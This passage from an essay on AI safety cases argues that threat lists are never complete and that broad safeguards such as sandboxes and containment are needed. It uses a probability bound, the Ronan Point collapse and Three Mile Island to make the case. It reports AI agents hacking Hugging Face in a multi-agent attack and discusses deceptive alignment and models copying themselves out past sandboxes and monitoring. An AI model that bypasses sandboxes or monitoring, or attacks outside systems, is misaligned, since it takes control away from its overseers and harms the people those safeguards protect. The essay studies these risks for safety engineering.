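P(harm) ≤ P(harm from listed threats) + P(harm from unlisted threats)

If the writer shows that the listed threats together carry at most a 0.05% chance of harm, and there is a 1% chance of harm from something nobody thought of, the total could be as high as 1.05%. Better evidence about the listed threats would hardly change that total.

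Feakins and colleagues give an example argument whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument supports this claim by examining two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a criminal used an honest, obedient model to shut down a country's hospitals, the top claim would be false, but every claim about the two events could still be true. Feakins and colleagues offer the argument only as a basic example, but a writer who copied its structure would need to add a claim that no other event could cause a catastrophe.

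Ronan Point, a 22-storey tower block in London, shows how people can miss a threat. In May 1968 a gas explosion in a kitchen on the 18th floor blew out the walls that supported the flats above. Those flats fell, and their weight brought down the corner of the building, killing four people. Engineers knew about gas explosions, and the structure met the rules of the time. But nobody had required them to consider whether the loss of one wall could bring down the flats above and below it. The government changed the rules afterwards.

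Stelling and colleagues found that most AI companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The companies concentrated on familiar categories such as cyberattacks and weapons. The scores measure written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice. One method the assessment covers is open-ended red teaming, in which people search for any dangerous behaviour instead of testing for a particular one.

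A developer can list a threat and still overestimate its protection against it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. The following year its agents hacked Hugging Face, and according to Business Today, the company then realised that its safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

The hack also involved hundreds of agents working together. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents, so an engineer who relied on it alone might have missed that part of the threat.

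No list of threats is certain to be complete, so a safety case also needs safeguards that work against threats nobody has named. A nuclear plant's containment building is one such safeguard. Designers and regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open. About half of the reactor core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material because its walls worked in much the same way whatever had started the accident.

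A sandbox can do the same for AI. If it has no connection to the outside, it stops the AI from attacking a hospital, using a stolen password, or copying itself out by a method nobody has thought of. But it protects people only from threats that have to break out. A developer who releases a chatbot deliberately sends the model's words to millions of readers, so the sandbox wouldn't stop harmful manipulation or a lethal poem.
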